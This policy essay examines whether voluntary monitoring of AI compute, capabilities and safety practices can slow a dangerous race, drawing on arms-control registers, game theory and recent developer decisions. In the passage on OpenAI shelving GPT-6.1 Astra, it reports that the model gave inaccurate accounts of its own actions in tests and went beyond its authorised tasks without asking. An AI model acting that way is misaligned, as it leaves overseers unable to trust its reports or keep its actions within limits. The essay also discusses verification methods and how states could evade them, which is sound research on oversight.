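The argument fits AI only partly. Coe and Vaynman explain agreements to limit arms, whereas monitoring without a treaty limits nothing. Other governments therefore need less certainty, because they aren't relying on a promise of restraint. But a developer that allows monitoring gets no restraint from its rivals in return, so even a small risk may make it refuse. Unlike most weapons, computing power also earns money, which makes restraint less attractive.

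Outsiders can spot a large data centre because it is slow to build and hard to hide, but they can't easily tell what its chips are doing. The same chips can serve customers or train a model for hacking, so checking their use is much more intrusive than counting them. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses to some degree, and states don't want to give up the civilian ones.

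The most important question in deciding what to disclose is what a rival would learn from it. Suppose Company A publishes that it has 300,000 chips. Company B now knows roughly how large a model A could train, but it still has to buy its own chips to match A. If A instead reveals a training method that needs a third as much compute, B can use it at once, and A can't take it back. With 200,000 chips, B could then do what previously took 600,000.

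Disclosing a chip count can still do harm, however. A low count can reveal weakness, as an inspection of Britain's stores would have done in the 1930s. Investors may lose confidence in a developer that has fewer chips than they thought. For a Chinese developer, a low count might show US officials that export controls are working, while a high one might prompt a smuggling investigation. But outsiders can already estimate chip counts within a range, so publishing a similar range would add little risk.

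The table puts indicators in rough order, from the least revealing to the most, and suggests what a developer could safely publish.

| Indicator | What a rival or attacker could learn | Main reason for secrecy | What to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model's score on a public test | Almost nothing, since others can run the test | None | The exact score |
| Installed compute | The largest model the developer could train | Commercial | A range |
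| Compute of a finished training run | Roughly what the model cost | Commercial | A rounded figure at release |
| Unreleased model's score | How far ahead the developer is | Commercial | A range, or the score after a delay |
| Size and date of a planned run | When to expect the next model | Commercial | Whether a much larger run is coming |
| Compute divided by activity | Which training methods the developer relies on | Commercial | The total only |
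| Protection of the weights | How to steal the model | Security | An inspector's verdict |
| Records of successful attacks in tests | How to repeat the attacks | Helps attackers | The success rate |
| Training method | How to build a similar model | Commercial, security | Nothing |

Military use could move any of these items to the bottom of the table. But for commercial developers, most of the best indicators of a build-up are in the top half. Secrecy mainly rules out a full public explanation of why a model has improved.

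### What governments report voluntarily

The UN Register of Conventional Arms shows how well voluntary reporting can work between rivals. The General Assembly created it in December 1991, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Each year the UN asks every government to report its imports and exports of seven kinds of major weapons, including tanks, combat aircraft and warships, and publishes the answers.

Participation was high at first and then fell sharply, although early counts overstated the fall because many governments reported late. *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers* (Holtom, Mensah and Nicolin, 2022) compares 124 reports in 2001 with 37 by mid-2022. UNIDIR's *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* (2022), by two of the same researchers, warned that participation could be the lowest in the Register's 30 years. The table compares early counts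 from Holtom and colleagues and from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, with an August 2026 count by the ATT Secretariat (2026), which administers the separate Arms Trade Treaty.

| Year of the arms transfers | States reporting, early count | States reporting, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 65 |
| 2022 | 74 | 79 |
| 2023 | 65 | 72 |
| 2024 | – | 76 |
| 2025 | – | 72 |

Participation is therefore well below its peak but has been fairly steady in recent years. Much of the long decline came from governments that had nothing to report. In 2000–2003, an average of 59% of reporting governments declared no transfers, compared with 10% for 2020. If those shares apply to the 124 reports for 2001 and the 65 for 2021, about 51 governments reported actual transfers for 2001 and about 58 did for 2021. This rough calculation suggests that the number of useful reports may not have fallen.

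A report of no transfers is still useful, because without it a monitor can't tell whether a government made none or is hiding them. A reporting scheme for AI should make it easy for a company to report that it has trained nothing above the threshold. It should also reuse existing paperwork. Holtom and colleagues list limited staff and overlapping reporting duties among the reasons governments stop reporting, and members of the Arms Trade Treaty can now use one report for both systems.

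UNODA estimates that the Register captures about 90% of the global arms trade by volume, because the largest exporters have mostly kept reporting. That is encouraging for AI, where a few developers hold most of the computing power that matters. But the reports vary in detail. China and Russia give only the number of items in each category. Russia reported sending 12 combat aircraft to Vietnam in 2021 without naming the type, while Belarus specified sending four MiG-29s to Serbia.

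The most serious gap is in weapons that a country makes for itself. Governments can choose whether to report these to the Register, and only four did so for 2021. UNODA's *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026) still made this information voluntary. A country that makes its own weapons can therefore build up its forces without reporting it, while a neighbour that imports the same weapons appears to be arming. An AI register that covered only imported chips would likewise miss the chips Huawei makes for the Chinese market.

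Even an incomplete register can expose wrongdoing. In 2008 pirates seized a ship carrying weapons from Ukraine to Kenya, shortly after Ukraine had reported earlier deliveries of tanks and artillery to Kenya. Journalists and UN specialists, who could compare Ukraine's public report with other evidence, found that at least some of the arms sent to Kenya had gone on to South Sudan.

Compulsory reporting would still leave gaps. *Ten Years of ATT Reporting* (Stohl and Bramlett, 2025) found that members of the Arms Trade Treaty had filed 87% of the reports due for 2015 but only 64% of those due for 2024. Part of this fall reflects late filing, since only 70% of the 2015 reports had been filed at a similar stage. Governments may also leave out commercially sensitive or national security information. Of the members that had reported on 2021 by October 2022, 31% chose to share their reports only with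 other members.

### The biological weapons exchange

The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no body to verify that its members comply. It now has 190 members, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. Since 1987, members have exchanged annual reports on matters such as high-security laboratories, defence research and unusual disease outbreaks, but in most years fewer than half of them reported.

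*BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, describes the exchange as promising but limited by low participation, doubts about accuracy and too little analysis. Many reports are hard to obtain because the UN publishes a report only if the government agrees, as UNODA's *CBM statistics* (2024) explains. The Soviet Union took part, but its reports left out a huge secret weapons programme, which Russia admitted to in 1992.

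Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a false report about a laboratory can look honest and is hard to disprove from outside, because a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine plant. A false count of AI chips is easier to catch, but a false report about an unreleased model is closer in difficulty to one about a laboratory.

### How open AI developers are

The best long-running measure of openness among AI companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023. Each company gets one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses adequately. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

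These averages exaggerate both the rise and the fall. In 2024 the researchers began inviting companies to submit their own reports, which brought out much new information. In 2025 they kept only 9 of the 100 questions unchanged and made several stricter, so a company could lose points without becoming more secretive. They also lowered the average by adding companies that disclosed little, such as xAI, which scored 14.

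There is still good evidence that some companies became more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that it used 6×10^23 FLOP to train its main model, but in 2025 it gave no figure. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6 and Anthropic's by 5. Google's and Anthropic's drops are small enough that the new questions might explain them.

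IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, so a company can answer nearly all the questions and stay in business. But IBM mainly sells to other businesses and doesn't compete at the frontier, where secrets are worth more. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. The latest edition, from 2025, appeared just before California's reporting law took effect. It also scores only public disclosure, so it wouldn't show whether companies now tell governments more in confidence.

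### Ranges, delays and pooled totals

The simplest way to reveal less is to report a range. In 2024, AI21 reported that training its model used between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of energy. A range reveals most when it changes. If a developer's reported range changes from "250,000 to 500,000 chips" to "500,000 to 1 million", rivals can infer that it recently had about 500,000. Reporting only once a quarter makes that inference less exact.

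Delayed reporting is also common. States are asked to report each year's transfers to the arms Register by the end of the following May, so a weapon delivered in January may not appear for almost 17 months. Chip counts go out of date too quickly for a delay that long, but six months would be tolerable for tracking a trend.

A developer can make a delayed report more credible by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of it in advance. The fingerprint is a short string of characters calculated from the report and a secret random number. Nobody can work backwards from it to the report, but even a small change to the report would produce a different fingerprint. When the developer publishes the report and the random number six months later, anyone can check that the figures haven't changed. The method needs only ordinary software, but it can't show that the original figures were true.

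Publishing only a pooled total partly hides how many chips each company has. Suppose company A has 300,000 chips, B has 500,000 and C has 200,000, and a government publishes only the total of 1 million. A can subtract its own chips and learn that B and C have 700,000 between them. If satellite images suggest that C has between 150,000 and 250,000, A can infer that B has between 450,000 and 550,000. If the pool included only two companies, each could calculate the other's exact number.

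Rounding the total to the nearest 250,000 would help, because A would then know only that B and C together have between 575,000 and 825,000. The government would also have to be careful when the membership changes. If C left the pool and the next total fell by 200,000 while A and B stayed the same, everyone could guess C's number. Statistical offices often withhold a total when too few companies contribute to it or one company dominates. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, that rule might block the most interesting figures.

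The developers could even calculate the total without telling a government their individual numbers. A picks a large random number, say 7,342,000, adds its own 300,000 chips and sends the result, 7,642,000, to B. B adds its 500,000 and sends 8,142,000 to C. C adds its 200,000 and returns 8,342,000 to A, which subtracts the random number and announces the total of 1 million. Nobody has seen anyone else's count. But A can still subtract its own chips from the total and learn that B and C have 700,000 between them, because the method protects the calculation, not what people can infer from the answer. Nobody can check whether B lied, either.

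Pooling developers' figures works for questions about the whole industry, such as how fast its computing power is growing, but not for early warning, because a total can't show which developer has suddenly doubled its number of chips.

### Trusted readers and secure rooms

A trusted intermediary can read the exact figures and publish only a conclusion, such as "no developer more than doubled its compute this quarter". Coe and Vaynman write that such a third party in principle eliminates the conflict between openness and security. However, both sides have to believe that it is impartial and that spies cannot infiltrate it. The CIA reportedly penetrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq, which made Saddam's suspicions of them reasonable. An intermediary that held every AI developer's secrets would be an equally attractive target for spies.

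Secure on-site access reduces that risk, because reviewers read sensitive records on the developer's premises and computers and take away only agreed notes. Intermediaries and on-site review are both already in use, as METR's work at Anthropic shows. But the developer controls the building and could leave a project off the list. Reviewers should choose some of the records themselves and compare them with outside evidence, such as the site's electricity use.

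Two rival governments may not agree on an intermediary. Each could instead use a domestic reviewer, and the governments could exchange the reviewers' short conclusions. That would protect secrets well, but each government would have to decide how much to trust a reviewer it hadn't chosen.

### Letting the chips testify

Hardware attestation would replace some of that trust with evidence from the chips. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts a program, a protected part of the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software and signs the fingerprint with the key. An auditor who trusts the manufacturer can check the signature and learn which software was running. Ideally, the chips could also prove that a training run stayed below 10^26 FLOP without showing the auditor the model or its data, much as the missile sensor revealed one fact and hid the rest.

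Part of this technology is on sale, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers Nvidia's H100 the most relevant product because the protected area is on the AI chip itself, not only on the processor beside it. But the paper cites an assessment that nobody can yet verify a workload in detail this way "without directly observing customer code or data". For now, attestation is much better at identifying approved software than at proving what an unknown training run did.

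*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also examines devices outside the chips. One would intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. Another would measure electricity use to see whether the declared jobs account for all the computing. Developers could add some of these devices to existing chips, whereas on-chip methods may require replacing insecure chips. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around both approaches until researchers make substantial progress.

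Attestation also covers only the chips that take part. If a developer has 300,000 attested chips and another 100,000 in an undeclared building, its report can leave out the 100,000 even if every signature is genuine. Chinese officials might doubt signatures from American chips, and American officials might doubt signatures from Huawei chips. Until these problems are better solved, attestation is worth testing in pilot projects but is not reliable enough to base reporting on.

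### What employees can reveal

An employee can reveal what a developer omitted from its report. Important parts of Iraq's weapons programmes came to light only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute. A monitoring system shouldn't have to depend on such chance events, so it needs a safe way for insiders to speak. Of the methods that Baker and colleagues review, whistleblower programmes are among the closest to being ready, because they need no new technology.

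How well such a programme works depends on how many people know the secret and how willing they are to report it:

chance that someone reports = 1 − (1 − chance per person)^number of people

Suppose 200 employees know that a developer has falsified its compute figure, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 87%. If only 20 people know, the chance falls to 18%. Legal protection that raised each person's chance to 3% would increase the chance for that group of 20 to 46%. But colleagues influence one another, and a developer can choose loyal people for a secret project, so the real chances are probably lower.

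Whistleblower protection has to cover the people who know the relevant facts. California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks when they report a serious danger or a breach of the law, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer who installs chips could know that the reported total is false but have no safety role. That engineer might have to rely on more general employment law.

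The channel should also be narrow, so that an employee can tell a designated official that a chip count is false without publishing the training method or the network's defences. Baker and colleagues also favour limited, non-public reporting. Such a channel answers the commercial and security objections fairly well, but not the military one. An official who receives a report about a secret military model works for the government that is keeping the model secret, and an employee who tells a foreign government instead risks prosecution as a spy.

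## Whether information without enforcement changes behaviour

A whistleblower or a quarterly form may reveal that a developer has doubled its computing power, but without a treaty nobody has to respond. Monitoring is therefore useful only if people choose to act differently because of what they learn. The argument that they will has three premises:

- Developers race partly because they are unsure what their rivals are doing.
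- Monitoring reduces that uncertainty.
- Developers and governments act with more care when they are better informed.

If all three hold, monitoring makes AI development safer even without penalties.

Uncertainty about a rival has driven at least one very dangerous race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes Albert Einstein's later remark that if he had known Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb, "I would have done nothing for the bomb". Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, has compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, according to Axios. But a developer may also race because it knows exactly how close its rival is, or because its investors expect growth, and better information removes neither reason.

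Monitoring reduces uncertainty about chips and released models, but less so about unreleased models, and it reveals little about intentions. A count of 300,000 chips doesn't show whether a company will hold back next year, though several quarters of restraint are some evidence that it will. The claim that better information leads to more care is the hardest to defend.

### Two games

Suppose Company A and a rival each choose either to take time for safety (restraint) or to race. The table shows A's payoffs in two versions of the game. The rival's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

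| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4 | 0 |
| A races, first game | 3 | 2 |
| A races, second game | 5 | 2 |

Let p be the probability, in A's view, that the rival will restrain itself. In the first game, A can expect:

restraint: 4p

racing: 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2

Restraint is at least as good for A as racing if p is two-thirds or more. If A puts p at 60% and a good monitoring report raises that estimate to 80%, A should switch from racing to restraint.

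A report that the rival is racing has the opposite effect. Suppose A thinks there is a 70% chance that its rival will restrain itself, which is high enough for A to do the same. If monitors then reveal exactly what the rival is doing, there is a 30% chance that A learns the rival is racing and races too. A's expected payoff rises from 2.8 to 3.4, but A becomes less likely to restrain itself. Accurate information helps whoever receives it, but it doesn't necessarily make the race safer.

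In the second game, racing is worth 3p + 2 and restraint is still worth 4p. Racing is better by at least 1 whatever p is, so news about the rival doesn't change the best choice.

Researchers disagree about which game describes the AI race between countries. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models it as a prisoner's dilemma. The paper measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so slowing down always makes a country less secure. But the formula leaves out the damage from an AI disaster, and that omission almost guarantees the result.

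*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues for the first game, on the grounds that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would risk war, loss of control of the AI, and a dangerous concentration of power at home. In its example, each country gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. A country should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same, though this result, too, depends mostly on the chosen numbers.

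In another example from the same paper, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. If monitoring convinced American officials that the chance of China building it was only 5%, they would hold back by the same reasoning.

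Information about the danger itself can matter even in the second game. Suppose racing alone is worth 10 if all goes well and 0 if it ends in disaster. A developer that puts the risk of disaster at 50% values racing alone at 5, so it is in the second game. If test results convince the developer that the risk is 70%, that value falls to 3, and the developer is in the first game. Tests of dangerous capabilities may therefore encourage restraint more than counts of a rival's chips do, if both developers believe the test results.

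Repetition also changes the second game. If A races against a restrained rival, it gains 1 in that round, but if the rival races in response, A gets 2 instead of 4 in every later round. Restraint is then the better choice for A if each round has at least a one-third chance of being followed by another. If the rival takes an extra round to notice, that chance has to be at least 58%. Quick monitoring therefore makes cooperation easier, although the rival's response is itself a penalty, imposed without a treaty. This doesn't work if the first developer to reach some capability wins for good, because the rival has no later round in which to respond.

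*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that voluntarily pause AI development and watch each other for secret advances, and examines how much time each has to respond. At the start, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so after two years the country that is behind would need less than six months. As this time shrinks, the countries need more monitoring to deter cheating, and eventually the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. In Gan's main example, that happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to almost 32 months, while doubling it makes cooperation impossible from the start. The exact months depend on payoffs Gan assumed, but the result is a good reason to develop cheap monitoring early.

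Some experimental evidence suggests that people react to a rival's choices. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 participants played a simple race in pairs. An unsafe move took a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1, but raised that player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum would make players more careful, but found no significant difference between 60% and 90%. In an exploratory analysis, the odds of an unsafe move were roughly 1.8 times as high after the rival had made one. Players who fell behind also took more risks. All players could see their rival's moves, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have acted without that information. It does suggest that people who learn what a rival has done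 tend to act similarly, whether the rival was careful or reckless.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, found that information can be harmful even if it is accurate. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random from between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down:

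score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score wins, and the chance of a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety. A higher maximum capability means that skill matters more than cutting corners. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. For two teams, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

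| Maximum capability | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The race is safest when the teams don't even know their own capability. Real developers know theirs fairly well, so monitoring would move them from the fourth column to the fifth. That would increase the danger in the first row, leave it unchanged in the second and reduce it in the third.

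When everyone's capability is public, the leader bases its safety level on the size of its lead. With enmity at 1, a leader that is 0.8 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster. If it is only 0.1 ahead, it cuts safety to 0.1 and the chance rises to 90%. Publishing capabilities therefore reduces the risk when there is a clear leader but increases it when the race is close.

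In that model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck, using a quantity they call decisiveness:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−decisiveness × lead in score))

Decisiveness measures how much a lead, rather than luck, determines who wins. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, and a 95% chance if it is 6. When luck decides most of the outcome, developers gain little by cutting corners. In the model's main example, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above.

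Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with two Cold War races, one of which was over long-range missiles. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have prevented that early rush. But the United States had more than 1,000 by 1965, so nearly all of its build-up came after it knew it was ahead. The case supports the claim that false beliefs can start a race much better than it supports the claim that correcting them will end it.

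The other race was in space, where the two sides were close. The Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. President Eisenhower had given the American programme low priority, but he sped it up after the launch, and the United States put up its own satellite within four months.

Anthropic and OpenAI are close competitors, so exact public scores for their unreleased AI systems could be the most dangerous kind of information in these models. The gap between the best American and Chinese systems is larger, so information about it might be calming. I would not put much weight on either prediction, because nobody knows how decisive a small lead in AI is. It could be very decisive if automated research lets the leader pull away. The models also cover only information about capability, not what happens when developers learn about each other's precautions or learn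 that the technology is more dangerous than they thought.

### What could follow a crossed threshold

Suppose a developer reports that its new model can take over a well-defended network, a capability that crosses an agreed threshold. The easiest response is consultation, in which other governments ask what the model can do, who can use it and what the developer plans next. An AI security institute or an outside evaluator could also conduct a closer review, which takes longer, by repeating the test, checking for cheating and examining the safeguards.

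The developer may also have made an if-then commitment, a promise about what it will do if a model reaches a stated capability. Anthropic (2026) says it built its first safety policy, from 2023, on this principle. For example, if a model could help someone make biological weapons, the company would introduce stricter protection against misuse and theft. A company can work out such a response calmly, before a valuable product is waiting for release. But the company itself writes the promise, judges whether the condition is met, and can change the promise later.

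Customers and insurers can add to the pressure on a developer. A hospital might delay buying its model, or an insurer might charge more for cover if the developer has no plan for containing the model. The Financial Action Task Force's public list creates similar pressure because banks and investors act on it. No comparable list exists for AI developers, and reports under the White House accord go only to company boards, so customers and insurers often have little information to act on.

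Legislators reacted most visibly in 2026. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, describes growing efforts in Congress to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill after security incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. TechSpot noted that OpenAI announced a slowdown just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that refused to slow down. OpenAI gave other reasons, including the attack on Hugging Face, so the timing doesn't prove that the threat worked.

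### How many alarms would be false

The right response to an alarm also depends on how likely the alarm is to be correct. Suppose 5% of models are dangerous, and a test detects 90% of dangerous models but also flags 10% of harmless ones. Of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous and the test flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 harmless ones. So only 45 of the 140 alarms, about 32%, are correct.

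The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common dangerous models are. If 1% of models were dangerous, about 8% of alarms would be correct, and if 30% were, about 79% would be. Testing only the largest models should therefore raise that share, as long as they are more likely to be dangerous than the rest.

A second test can also help. If it is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first test's, it would leave about 50 alarms, of which 81% would be correct. But the two tests together would miss nine or ten dangerous models instead of five. It makes sense to respond to a first alarm with questions and another test, and to save public warnings or a delayed release for alarms that remain afterwards. A developer can restrict access to the model in the meantime.

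False alarms could also undermine restraint in the first game. Suppose the same percentages apply to alarms that a rival has abandoned restraint. After an alarm, there is still a 68% chance that the rival is restrained, just above the two-thirds threshold at which restraint becomes the better choice. A developer that understands this should hold back, but one that takes the alarm at face value will race and may provoke a restrained rival into racing too.

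### OpenAI slows down

OpenAI provides the best recent evidence that test results can change a developer's behaviour. On 7 August 2026 it said it could not rule out that its coming model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level for cyber capabilities in its own safety framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI also paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules. It has since described some of those rules, such as stronger isolation for any work that runs code written by a model. It later released Astra as GPT-6 Astra.

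In September OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI publicly confirmed the decision.

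No law required OpenAI to shelve the model, and the company had good reason to keep releasing products because it was preparing to go public. It had also slowed work in August while its closest rival, Anthropic, did not. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had just said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. OpenAI's restraint is hard to explain if developers always prefer to race.

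But the case supports only part of the argument for monitoring. OpenAI acted on its own tests of its own models, not on information about a rival. It also had other reasons to slow down. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left if the company hadn't paused. And shelving a release is a smaller sacrifice than stopping research. The decision may have delayed OpenAI's next release by only about a month, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

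### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

In February 2026, the third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the company's commitment to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. The main reason it gives is that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. One executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

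Anthropic gave three further reasons. The most important for monitoring is that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not show that the risk was either low or high. A long laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The company also said that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet some of the strictest security requirements alone.

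Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, write that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a very costly pause. They point out that a footnote also let the company lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same capability without equivalent ones. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. That preference is reasonable, but their account also means that the industry's most famous if-then commitment was weaker than many people thought.

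The new policy contains a much better opportunity for monitoring than the old one. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if necessary in either of two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead.
- It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument about their own. It will then delay until its protections are at least as good as theirs.

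Both promises depend on information about rivals, and Anthropic concedes that it will often not have enough to tell whether they apply. Good monitoring could supply that information, though Anthropic would still decide for itself whether the evidence was strong enough. The promises are close to the conditional commitment that *The Manhattan Trap* recommends, in which one side promises to cooperate if the other does.

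A company can also use information about its rivals to justify weaker safeguards. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). A monitor that exposed such a release might lead OpenAI to lower its own standards.

### Were the earlier pledges kept?

In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing and security. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their public conduct in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The average score was 53%, and OpenAI did best with 83%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those companies may have good defences that they prefer not to describe, so a low score is stronger evidence that a company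 discloses little than that it neglects security.

At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies pledged to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, and 20 companies eventually signed the pledge. Williams and Freund count 12 companies with frameworks in early 2026, so at least eight signatories had not published one a year after the deadline. Publishing a framework is also much easier than following it. In August 2025, 60 British legislators accused Google of breaking the pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety information. Google said it was meeting its commitments.

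These pledges clearly changed some behaviour, since few companies had safety frameworks before 2023. They worked best when companies had promised to publish a document, which anyone could then look for. This supports the case for monitoring, but the companies that ignored the deadline suffered no obvious harm.

### The case for binding rules

The best argument for binding rules is that information changes the behaviour only of people willing to act on it. If one reckless developer could cause a global catastrophe, it isn't enough for most to be careful. If each of ten developers has an independent 90% chance of heeding a serious warning, the chance that all ten do is only 35%.

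Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want a worldwide ban on training runs above a limit such as 10^24 FLOP, backed by inspections and sanctions. A run of 2×10^26 FLOP would be 200 times that limit.

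Knowing about a violation also doesn't stop it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that agreements relying on verification alone could become unstable if states feared a sudden breakout. With almost instant verification, a state would have to gain a decisive advantage perhaps within hours, before others could respond, whereas quarterly reporting could give it three months.

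This argument strongly supports the view that monitoring can't replace rules if the danger is as great as these researchers believe, but it gives little reason not to monitor now. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist, and a government can't enforce a limit on training compute if it doesn't know where the chips are.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, three of the same researchers (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) find no technological obstacle to tracking chip shipments, requiring reports on capabilities or having outsiders evaluate models. Location tracking built into the chips is much less ready. They want international tracking of AI hardware to begin soon because it will only get harder. Routine reporting could also build trust, since governments that had exchanged accurate figures for several years would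 have some reason to believe each other when negotiating limits.

Evidence may not persuade anyone to act. Anthropic had hoped that crossing its capability thresholds would help convince other companies and governments to act, but says this mostly didn't happen. Rivals may also refuse an agreement, however much evidence there is, because they fear what inspectors could learn. Worse, a government could use voluntary monitoring as an excuse to put off harder decisions.

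A government could guard against that by making an if-then commitment of its own. For example, it could announce that if any leading developer fails to report for two quarters in a row, or if outside evaluators twice confirm a dangerous capability without adequate safeguards, it will introduce a bill to make reporting or safeguards compulsory. Developers would then have a reason to cooperate before any penalty existed. The promise would be no more binding than a company's, but voters and opposition parties could see when the condition had been met.
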